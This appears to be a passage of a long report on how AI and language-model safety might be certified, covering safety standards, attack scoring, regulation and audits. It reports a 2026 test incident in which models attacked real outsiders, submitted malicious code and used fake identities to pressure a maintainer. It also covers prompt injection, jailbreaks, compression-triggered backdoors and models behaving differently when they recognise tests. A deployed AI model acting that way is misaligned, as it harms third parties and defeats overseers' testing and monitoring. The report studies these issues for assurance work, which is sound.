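ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, with the same title. Unlike a report, a specification can contain requirements, so developers could claim to conform to it. It will have three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, Part 1 will set requirements for using AI in safety functions, using conventional functions to keep AI systems safe, and using AI as a development tool. Developers are meant to use Part 1 with the existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2 describes guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 will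 give examples.

Part 3 is still a draft. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee version on April 11, 2026. According to ISO/IEC's summary, Part 3 will include general material on how security threats can affect safety and more detailed material on machine learning. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI in cars. It builds on ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to cars and deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough. For example, a camera network may overlook a wheelchair without any programming mistake or broken chip, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls an output insufficiency. The specification explains how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its data, argue that the remaining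 risk is acceptable, and monitor the component on the road. It covers the AI as part of one vehicle with a known task, but a general language model has no such task.

### A share of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe, who worked for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose applying the standard's numerical requirements to AI. An assessor would treat the AI as a mathematical model that behaves randomly, and count its errors toward the same limit as random hardware failures. TR 5469 also describes treating the AI as such a model, but its steps don't include the shared limit.

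Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measurement. The measurements of left objects follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the program answers "right" whenever the measurement is above z. It misjudges a left object with probability

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given point. Because m and σ are estimates from a sample, the assessor uses cautious limits for both and allows a probability γ that each limit is wrong. The total charge is α + 2γ.

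At SIL 1, the whole system may fail in at most 0.1 of demands. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the AI, which they divide into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. The threshold z must then be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. If the same shares applied at SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, z would have to be 4.06 standard deviations above the mean. Only one measurement in 40,000 lies that far out on a bell curve, so a sample of a few thousand could hardly show whether the real measurements follow the curve there. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that developers would have to justify assuming a bell curve, and they call the example academic.

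Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model's errors, so its share would have to be estimated by sampling. The conditions for statistical tests then apply again, above all that the test inputs resemble those in use. TR 5469 makes the same assumption and accepts that the result is a confidence limit on the error rate rather than an absolute bound.

### How much a good process proves

IEC 61508 also relies on development methods, and critics have long objected that nobody has measured well how much these methods reduce failure rates. The standard pairs stricter methods with lower failure rates, but it doesn't demonstrate that software built by SIL 3 methods fails a tenth as often as software built by SIL 2 methods. A direct comparison would need many similar programs and, at these rates, tens of millions of hours of operation. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National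 Research Council committee found little good data on the subject and asked developers for direct evidence about the product itself.

Evidence about the development process can still reduce the amount of testing needed. In the Bayesian calculation described earlier, a record of careful development that raised an assessor's initial confidence from 50 to 90 percent would replace more than 2,400 tests. But the assessor has to judge whether the record justifies that much confidence, and assessors have even less experience to base that judgment on with language models, because developers change their methods from one model to the next.

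Records are more clearly useful for checking the conditions that other evidence depends on. They can show that the tests used the named version, that the test emails weren't in the training data, and that someone other than the developers chose the judge. An auditor can confirm these facts about the process without knowing how it affects failure rates.

### What "SIL 2 language model" could mean

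Strictly speaking, a SIL applies to a safety function, not to a component. The same relay can serve one function at SIL 1 and another at SIL 2, depending on how often staff test it and the equipment around it. A provider that sold a "SIL 2 language model" without naming a function would not have specified the hazard, the safe action or how often the function would be needed.

Once the model's function is specified, the per-demand figures are feasible to test. Suppose the model protects the tank and is allowed half of the SIL 2 limit of 1 failure in 100 demands. About 600 tests without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that it stays within that share. However, real emergencies occur once in ten years, so almost all the tests would have to be simulations, and the result would be reliable only to the extent that they resemble a real emergency.

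The per-hour figures are far stricter than the per-demand ones. If a model handles 500,000 safety-related messages a year, or about 57 an hour, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours means fewer than one per 57 million messages. A buyer who used the per-demand column by mistake would accept a failure rate about 570,000 times as high.

The model does badly when judged by the methods IEC 61508 lists. TR 5469 reviews those lists one by one and finds that many methods still apply to AI, including black-box testing, impact analysis and version control. But it calls coding standards "very difficult" to apply to the model itself, and considers formal verification of a whole AI system hardly possible. Some methods can also be satisfied without proving much. A neural network usually has no branching statements, so a single test message could run nearly every line of the code that computes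 its answer. The developers would then have almost complete statement coverage, but would know almost nothing about how the model would respond to the next message.

The calculation also does not account for an attacker. IEC 61508 calls for a security analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but the SIL comes from multiplying two rates, which is correct only if the function is no more likely to fail when the danger arises than at other times. An attacker can cause the danger and the failure together. Suppose someone who can raise the pressure also adds a note to the operators' log that makes the model do nothing. The chance of failure is then close to 1, whatever the test results were. One such attack every 20 years would burst the tank at 100 times the tolerable rate.

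A plant operator could reasonably claim "a SIL 2 shut-off function, with a language model that cannot disable it." The rating would come from the pressure switch, relay and valve. If the model detects problems early and halves the number of emergencies, the plant benefits without having to rely on the model.

### Security levels for industrial systems

Industrial engineers have a separate set of standards for attacks, IEC 62443. It grades protection by the attacker it should withstand:

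| Security level | Attacker or event |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, the same specialized knowledge and high motivation |

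The security levels come closer to the threat model that a certificate for a language model needs, but they include no probability of success and no budget in hours or dollars. They are also open to Herley's complaint about "sufficiently motivated" attackers, because nobody can show that an attacker's motivation was only moderate. A security level and a SIL with the same number are unrelated, so SL 2 doesn't extend a SIL 2 claim to attacks.

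In practice, assessors determine which level a product can support by checking for required features. At SL 1, for example, a system must identify and authenticate its human users. At SL 2 it must identify each person uniquely, at SL 3 it must require more than a password from anyone on an untrusted network, and at SL 4 it must do so on every network. These features make it harder to reach a language model, but they don't affect how the model responds to authorized users. FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that a universal jailbreak of the weakest models is well within the means of the SL 2 attacker.

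At every level, the system must check the syntax and content of any input that directly affects what it does. A program can confirm that a pressure reading is a number within the sensor's range. In a prompt injection attack, however, a note with a hidden instruction is grammatical text like any other, and only the model under attack interprets its content. It is therefore hard to see how a language model that acts on free text could meet this requirement by itself, even at SL 1. Ordinary software could meet it by checking the proposed action instead, because "close valve 3" has a syntax and a limited set of permitted values.

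## What happened to certified and tested products in use

The Common Criteria standard gives each attack a score, whereas IEC 62443 describes attackers in words. Laboratories have evaluated smart cards, firewalls and operating systems under Common Criteria for more than 20 years, long enough to see how well products certified against attackers resist them in use.

### Scoring an attack

An evaluator at an accredited laboratory looks for ways to break the product and scores each attack on five factors. Harder attacks get more points. The table shows three of the steps for each factor on the general scale; smart cards have a separate scale.

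| Factor | Easy | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to two months: 7 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 | Several custom-built kinds: 9 |

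Suppose an attack takes six weeks and requires an expert, sensitive design documents, unlimited access and specialized equipment. It scores 7 + 6 + 7 + 0 + 4 = 24. The product misses the highest of the four levels of resistance by one point, because the evaluator must find no workable attack that scores below 25.

The scale can also be applied to language models. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Such a jailbreak might score 0 for time, 6 for expertise and 7 for inside knowledge, and the total of 13 is enough only for the lowest level. If someone then published the jailbreak, any layperson could copy it, and the score would fall to 0 even though the model had not changed.

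A score measures effort, so it can't replace the failure probability in the retailer's certificate. But it would describe the attacker's knowledge and budget more precisely than a phrase like "sophisticated means."

### Certified chips with weak keys

RSA, a common method for encryption and digital signatures, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can sign documents as the owner. In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, discovered that a software library in Infineon's security chips picked only primes of the form

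p = kM + (65537^a mod M)

where k and a are random and M is the product of the first few dozen primes, or more for longer keys. This makes primes quick to generate but leaves far fewer to choose from. If M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime could leave any of 48 remainders after division by M, but a prime of this form could leave only 12. In the real library, a 256-bit prime had about 99 bits of randomness. The researchers estimated that rented computers could break a 1,024-bit key for less than $100 and a 2,048-bit key for $20,000 to $40,000. They called the attack ROCA.

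Chips with the flaw had been on the market since at least 2012 and were certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic modules. Estonia had put them in about 750,000 identity cards, and in November 2017 it suspended the cards' digital certificates until holders updated them. Infineon said the certifiers had found no mathematical weakness.

Every weak key encrypted and signed correctly, so a tester could have tried a million of them without seeing a failure. Running more of these tests would not have exposed the weakness, because somebody first had to think of checking the keys for a pattern. Anyone who knew the pattern could recognize an affected key from its public key in a fraction of a second.

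### A snapshot of one version

Researchers at Masaryk University now also study the certificates themselves. One of them, Mariia Bakhtina, explains in an interview, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), that a Common Criteria certificate covers a defined product in a defined configuration, which a laboratory has evaluated against the vendor's written claims. Buyers tend to assume it covers the product's security in general. A vendor of email filters could likewise write a claim that covers only last year's prompt injections, and a laboratory could truthfully certify it.

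Bakhtina's team matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Outside smart cards, vendors or researchers disclosed about six in ten of these vulnerabilities after the product was certified. This figure doesn't measure how many certified products had a vulnerability, so it is not a failure rate. But a buyer who reads only the certificate will miss most of the known vulnerabilities in the affected products.

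### The July 2026 incident

Language models have no such long record of certificates, but developers and government institutes test the leading ones heavily. One of those tests went wrong in July 2026, when UK AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, and in ten of them an agent acted against real people or organizations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

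The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Customers could not buy the models in this configuration, so the incident would not by itself refute a certificate for a model with its filters on.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. A certifier shouldn't attach an ordinary confidence interval to that figure, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

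Tests before release had given little warning. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark and behaved about as well overall as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. But in July the model attacked outsiders while working on its assigned task, without any injected instruction. Prompt-injection benchmarks don't test for that. In September, after studying four similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. That auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

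Asking a model about the harm an action would cause may not show an assessor whether the model will take that action. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the July run in a simulation for UK AISI's detailed analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

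### Safer, or better at spotting tests

Newer models did better, and the two organizations disagree about why. Anthropic replayed the run without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points, compared with 0 to 13 percent for newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

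| Anthropic model | Share of runs | OpenAI model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

The newer Anthropic models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of whether they behave as intended much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026) adds that the company doubts that test awareness explains it. Two certifiers could therefore accept the same counts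 and still disagree about whether to certify Opus 5.5.

A little algebra shows how much is at stake. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, a its failure rate in those runs, and b its failure rate in the others. The tester measures

wa + (1 − w)b

but the rate in ordinary use is close to b. If a model never fails when it recognizes a test, recognizes nine tests in ten, and otherwise fails 10 percent of the time, the tester will measure 1 percent. For such a model, 2,995 tests without a failure would limit b only to 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

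Evidence about a and b is thin. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). Peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one very obvious trap. Anthropic also found internal readings linking Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

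A model can also look worse than it is when it recognizes a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it might be more careful when the results are real.

Testers can try to make tests harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI laboratory and examined whether the models could tell such tests from real use. For ordinary mail, the retailer has the easier option of giving the assistant real emails as they arrive, recording the refunds it requests, and letting employees decide. Attack tests will still contain invented emails.

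Test results depend heavily on the scenario, even when a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders in at most 1 percent of the institute's simulated runs but took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time in Anthropic's re-creation of similar incidents.

### Changes that nobody announces

Several kinds of change can void a certificate without the retailer's knowledge. The most obvious is new weights, which aren't always safer than the old ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model attacked more often than two of its predecessors. Customers can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites Stanford research in which fine-tuning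 attacks got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 57 percent.

Changing a model's standing instructions can affect its behavior as much as changing its weights. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for hours, and xAI blamed a change in the instructions sent to the model, which was itself unchanged. Adding a tool can also cause harm, even if the model's answers stay the same. If the retailer lets its assistant change delivery addresses, a thief could trick it into redirecting goods, however well it handles refunds. Brinsa therefore argues that approval should cover a documented combination of model, permitted actions and controls, and that a change to any of them should reopen the approval.

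Providers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which saves memory. In 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich built models that behaved normally before compression and maliciously afterward. The software that runs a model can also change the model's behavior. In September 2025 Anthropic traced weeks of poor answers from Claude to three bugs in its serving systems, one of which sometimes discarded the most likely token. Anthropic's routine evaluations had not caught the bugs.

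The users can change too. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported on a test of a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. The program was not a language model, but the problem is the same. It missed two-thirds of cases and distinguished patients with sepsis from others much less well than its developer had reported from other hospitals.

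A checksum of the model file would detect only new weights and compression. The retailer would need separate records of the instructions, tools, serving software and mail. A certificate can also go out of date even if the product stays the same, because attackers improve. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that Britain's NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

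### Agreeing on changes in advance

Common Criteria has long distinguished minor changes from major ones. For a minor change, the vendor submits an analysis of its impact, and the certifier can extend the certificate. A major change requires a new evaluation. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, since one added sentence in its instructions may have large effects.

The maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the maker can instead seek authorization for planned changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to the FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and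 assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without new permission if they meet the criteria in the protocol. Other significant changes still need a new application.

A plan for the refund assistant might permit new filter rules and small edits to the instructions, but no new tools or languages. Its protocol would have to be practical to repeat for each update. With weekly updates, testing each version on 2,995 fresh emails would require judging about 156,000 emails a year, almost a third of the retailer's mail. Repeating the 60 attack campaigns each time would take 3,120 campaigns a year, which is not feasible.

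For ordinary mail, the retailer can test the new version with less work. It can run the old and new versions on the same 29,956 randomly chosen emails and have a program compare the refunds they request. People need to judge the answers only where the two versions differ. If all the requests match, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that the versions differ on at most 1 email in 10,000. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, with at least 90 percent confidence in the combined result.

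This comparison doesn't extend to attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare emails on which the new version behaves differently. The retailer could rerun known attacks after every update and commission new campaigns each quarter. Between campaigns, the attack figure in the certificate would describe an earlier version.

### Monitoring and updating

In June 2026 NIST (2026) argued for replacing one-time approval with a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of AI security. NIST bases its argument on Vassilev's theorem, though the proposal doesn't depend on the theorem. Help Net Security describes three parts of the proposal: red teams search constantly for new attacks, developers update the safeguards against each one they find, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend.

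Speed of repair then matters as much as resistance. Suppose attackers discover six working tricks a year, each trick works for four days before the retailer blocks it, and each costs $500 a day. The yearly loss is

6 × 4 × $500 = $12,000

Blocking each trick within one day would reduce this to $3,000, even if the assistant were no harder to deceive.

A certificate can still cover some aspects of a constantly updated product, even though each new filter rule makes the previous version obsolete. A change control plan solves part of this problem by certifying the procedure for changes together with the first version. The gate's cap on refunds also remains in force after an update. An issuer could certify the monitoring as well, for example by promising that staff will block at least 95 percent of confirmed attacks within two days. By the zero-failure rule, blocking 59 attacks in a row on time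 would support that promise at 95 percent confidence, if future attacks are no harder to block. The retailer could collect this evidence with drills, by sending its own harmless attacks without telling the staff who watch for them.

Updates can cause new problems, such as the false alarms from Zhang and colleagues' retrained detector, so the retailer should check after each update that honest customers still get their refunds.

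### Failures that nobody reports

Experience in use has a great advantage over tests because the emails are real. If the retailer handles 500,000 emails in a year without a forbidden refund, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6 in a million. But that assumes somebody would have noticed every failure. Customers complain when they are wrongly refused a refund, but have good reason not to report one they shouldn't have received. The retailer would have to audit a random sample of approved refunds to estimate how many forbidden ones go unnoticed.

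Even AI developers overlook serious failures. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the search had left out. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. One of its monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident among these, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. UK AISI discovered its own incident through general network security, when data left a test system through the anonymity network Tor. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that the common failure in the year's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

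Attackers can also choose when to be noticed. The weak keys in Infineon's chips attracted no public attention for at least five years, and anyone who had discovered the flaw earlier could have kept it secret. Someone who finds a phrase that makes the refund assistant pay may also save it until it is worth more. If the retailer raises the limit on automatic refunds from $100 to $1,000 because it saw no attacks for a year, that person may then have a reason to use the phrase.

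## AI certificates and audits now available or proposed

Companies can already get AI certificates, but these certify quite different things. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages its AI. AIUC-1, a private standard from 2025, covers a particular AI agent and involves testing it. The European Union's AI Act will impose legal requirements on certain systems. None of the three sets a maximum failure rate or specifies how much attacker effort a product must withstand.

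| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A company's management system for AI | A named agent, with its tools and safeguards | An AI system with a stated purpose |
| Tests | Audit of documents and practice; the company chooses how to test its models | Attacks and other tests at least every three months, plus an audit of controls | The provider's own tests; an outside body checks some products |
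| Issuer | A certification body | The company that wrote the standard | The provider; an outside body for some products |
| Validity | Three years, with annual checks | Twelve months | Up to four or five years for an outside body's certificate |
| Maximum failure rate | None | None | None, but the provider must declare accuracy |
| Attacker's budget | None | None | None |

### Certifying a company's procedures

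The audit for ISO/IEC 42001 has two stages, according to the certification body DQS. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains that auditors first review the company's documents and then check whether the company follows them. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the certifiers.

Under the standard, a company documents how it verifies and validates its AI systems, but it chooses the methods and the pass mark. A retailer whose policy accepted one forbidden refund in 50 could follow that policy, keep perfect records and deserve its certificate. The certificate is still some evidence that somebody at the retailer is responsible for the assistant and would investigate a complaint.

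### Certifying a tested agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, develops the AIUC-1 standard and sells insurance for AI agents. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, reproduces the standard's requirements. Outside auditors examine the vendor's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate.

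One of AIUC's examples is an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The vendor must show that the agent can call only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that it logs every call. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. These controls resemble the gate in front of the payment system, although the standard doesn't require a proof that the gate works.

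The requirements also call for attacks at least once a quarter, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. They don't specify the number of attempts, the testers' skill or hours, or the attack success rate at which an agent fails. Either a month of attacks by a skilled team or an afternoon of automated attacks could satisfy the wording. The main evidence on misuse for cyberattacks or weapons development is the model developer's own test results.

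The vendor decides which changes to the agent need formal approval. The standard suggests a 10 percent change in test performance as one trigger. If the refund assistant's failure rate rose from 1 in 1,000 emails to 1 in 20, its share of correct answers would fall by only about 5 percent, too little to trigger approval. A new model or a major change to the instructions would need approval regardless of test performance.

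Limebear, who works for the certified vendor ElevenLabs, says in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that the company's voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The tests imitate known AI incidents, so they aren't a random sample of customer conversations, and Limebear doesn't say how many failed. If they had been a random sample and none had failed, the zero-failure rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,950. For a single category of average size, with 417 tests, the limit would be 0.7 percent.

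Vendors also repair weaknesses before they receive the certificate, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. The repairs are good for customers, but a buyer should ask which tests AIUC repeated afterward. Fin adds that a certificate usually covers a specific product and doesn't guarantee its safety.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan and those that act as safety components in products such as elevators. The refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a model that assessed whether the retailer's customers could buy on credit would.

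Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The article uses "robustness" mainly to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a backup system might provide this resilience. It covers attacks under cybersecurity, where providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it fits the description of an input designed to cause mistakes.

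A certifier cannot measure a system against the word "appropriate". Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows one can presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025. The main standards were originally due in 2025, but the two bodies hoped to finish them by the end of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from August 2, 2026. Lawmakers cited the delay to standards as a reason.

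Article 15 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Machinery will have equivalent requirements under its own regulation by the later date. Without harmonised standards for robustness and cybersecurity, each provider has to decide what level of each is appropriate and be ready to defend its choice.

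For most listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Outside certifiers mainly assess biometric systems and regulated products. A system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as the provider's declaration covers them. A buyer would need to check whether the declaration covers attacks on the model or only attacks on the software around it.

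Older systems are also exempt. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type without certification until it significantly changes the design. Providers and regulators could easily disagree about what counts as a significant change to a language model, as with major changes under Common Criteria.

The 2026 regulation also has a ban that comes closer to requiring resistance to jailbreaks. Providers may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates intimate images of real people without their consent, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Those measures must account for foreseeable workarounds that need no "significant technical modification." This threat model is partial because it appears to exclude attackers who retrain the system. The ban specifies no number of attempts or success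 rate, and the word "foreseeable" could lead to the kind of dispute Herley warns about.

### Government tests in the United States

On June 2, 2026, the US president signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete. Participation is voluntary, and the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

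The tests help the government decide which models need special handling before release. The government asks developers of models above a classified threshold to give it access for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners." Even with full details, a retailer could not use the results as a robustness certificate, because a model that is poor at hacking can still be easy to trick into paying a refund.

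The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

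State laws have focused on AI developers. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will from January 1, 2027. These laws could give a certifier useful information about a model's developer, but a developer audit doesn't cover the instructions, filters and tools that a retailer adds.

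### A profession and a watchdog

Britain has tried to increase the supply of AI assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and estimates that they contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, a figure it says could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are reduced. Independent firms make up a fairly small part of this market. The roadmap favors professional certification for the people who assess AI, along with work on their skills and access to information, but the government that published it has since left office. Certifying assessors is a reasonable first step while there is no settled way to certify the systems, but a qualified assessor still needs a test with a pass mark.

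Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful institution in July 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wants a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Most of the board members would be independent.

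The proposed tests cover dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Like the federal tests, they would evaluate the model before anyone built it into a product. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a government agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. According to Axios, the two men disagree mainly about who should hold the authority.

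### Who pays, and who picks the examiner

With AIUC-1, the vendor chooses its auditor. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that auditors compete for repeat business and may therefore examine a client less closely. Suppose each auditor has an independent 20 percent chance of passing a weak product. A vendor that could try five of them, and show buyers only the best result, would get a pass 67 percent of the time:

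1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

Publishing every failed attempt would remove much of this advantage. AIUC's own testing also limits it, because a vendor can't avoid AIUC by changing auditors.

AIUC itself, however, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, adds that AIUC helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them. Sigman works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor. By contrast, international rules forbid certifiers of management systems to consult on the systems they certify.

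Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. This incentive applies only to losses that the policy covers and AIUC bears. An insurer can also profit from a weak product by charging enough. If an assistant loses $12,000 a year to fraud, an annual premium of $15,000 covers the loss. The insurer therefore needs an accurate estimate of the failure rate more than it needs a low failure rate. Buyers would benefit greatly from that estimate if the insurer published it.

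An industry-funded body like the one Hassabis proposes could avoid auditor shopping, because if every developer had to pay the same body regardless of test results, none could threaten to take its business elsewhere. The companies could still jointly press for easier tests, so the independent board majority and government oversight would matter. Publicly funded research centers would depend less on the industry but could be reluctant to embarrass the agencies that fund them.

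### What evaluators can see and publish

Two agreements from late 2026 gave outsiders much closer access than a certifier usually has. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

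OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

In its first assessment under the Anthropic agreement, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also said that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration, a criticism it might not have been able to make if it had needed Anthropic's permission to publish. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

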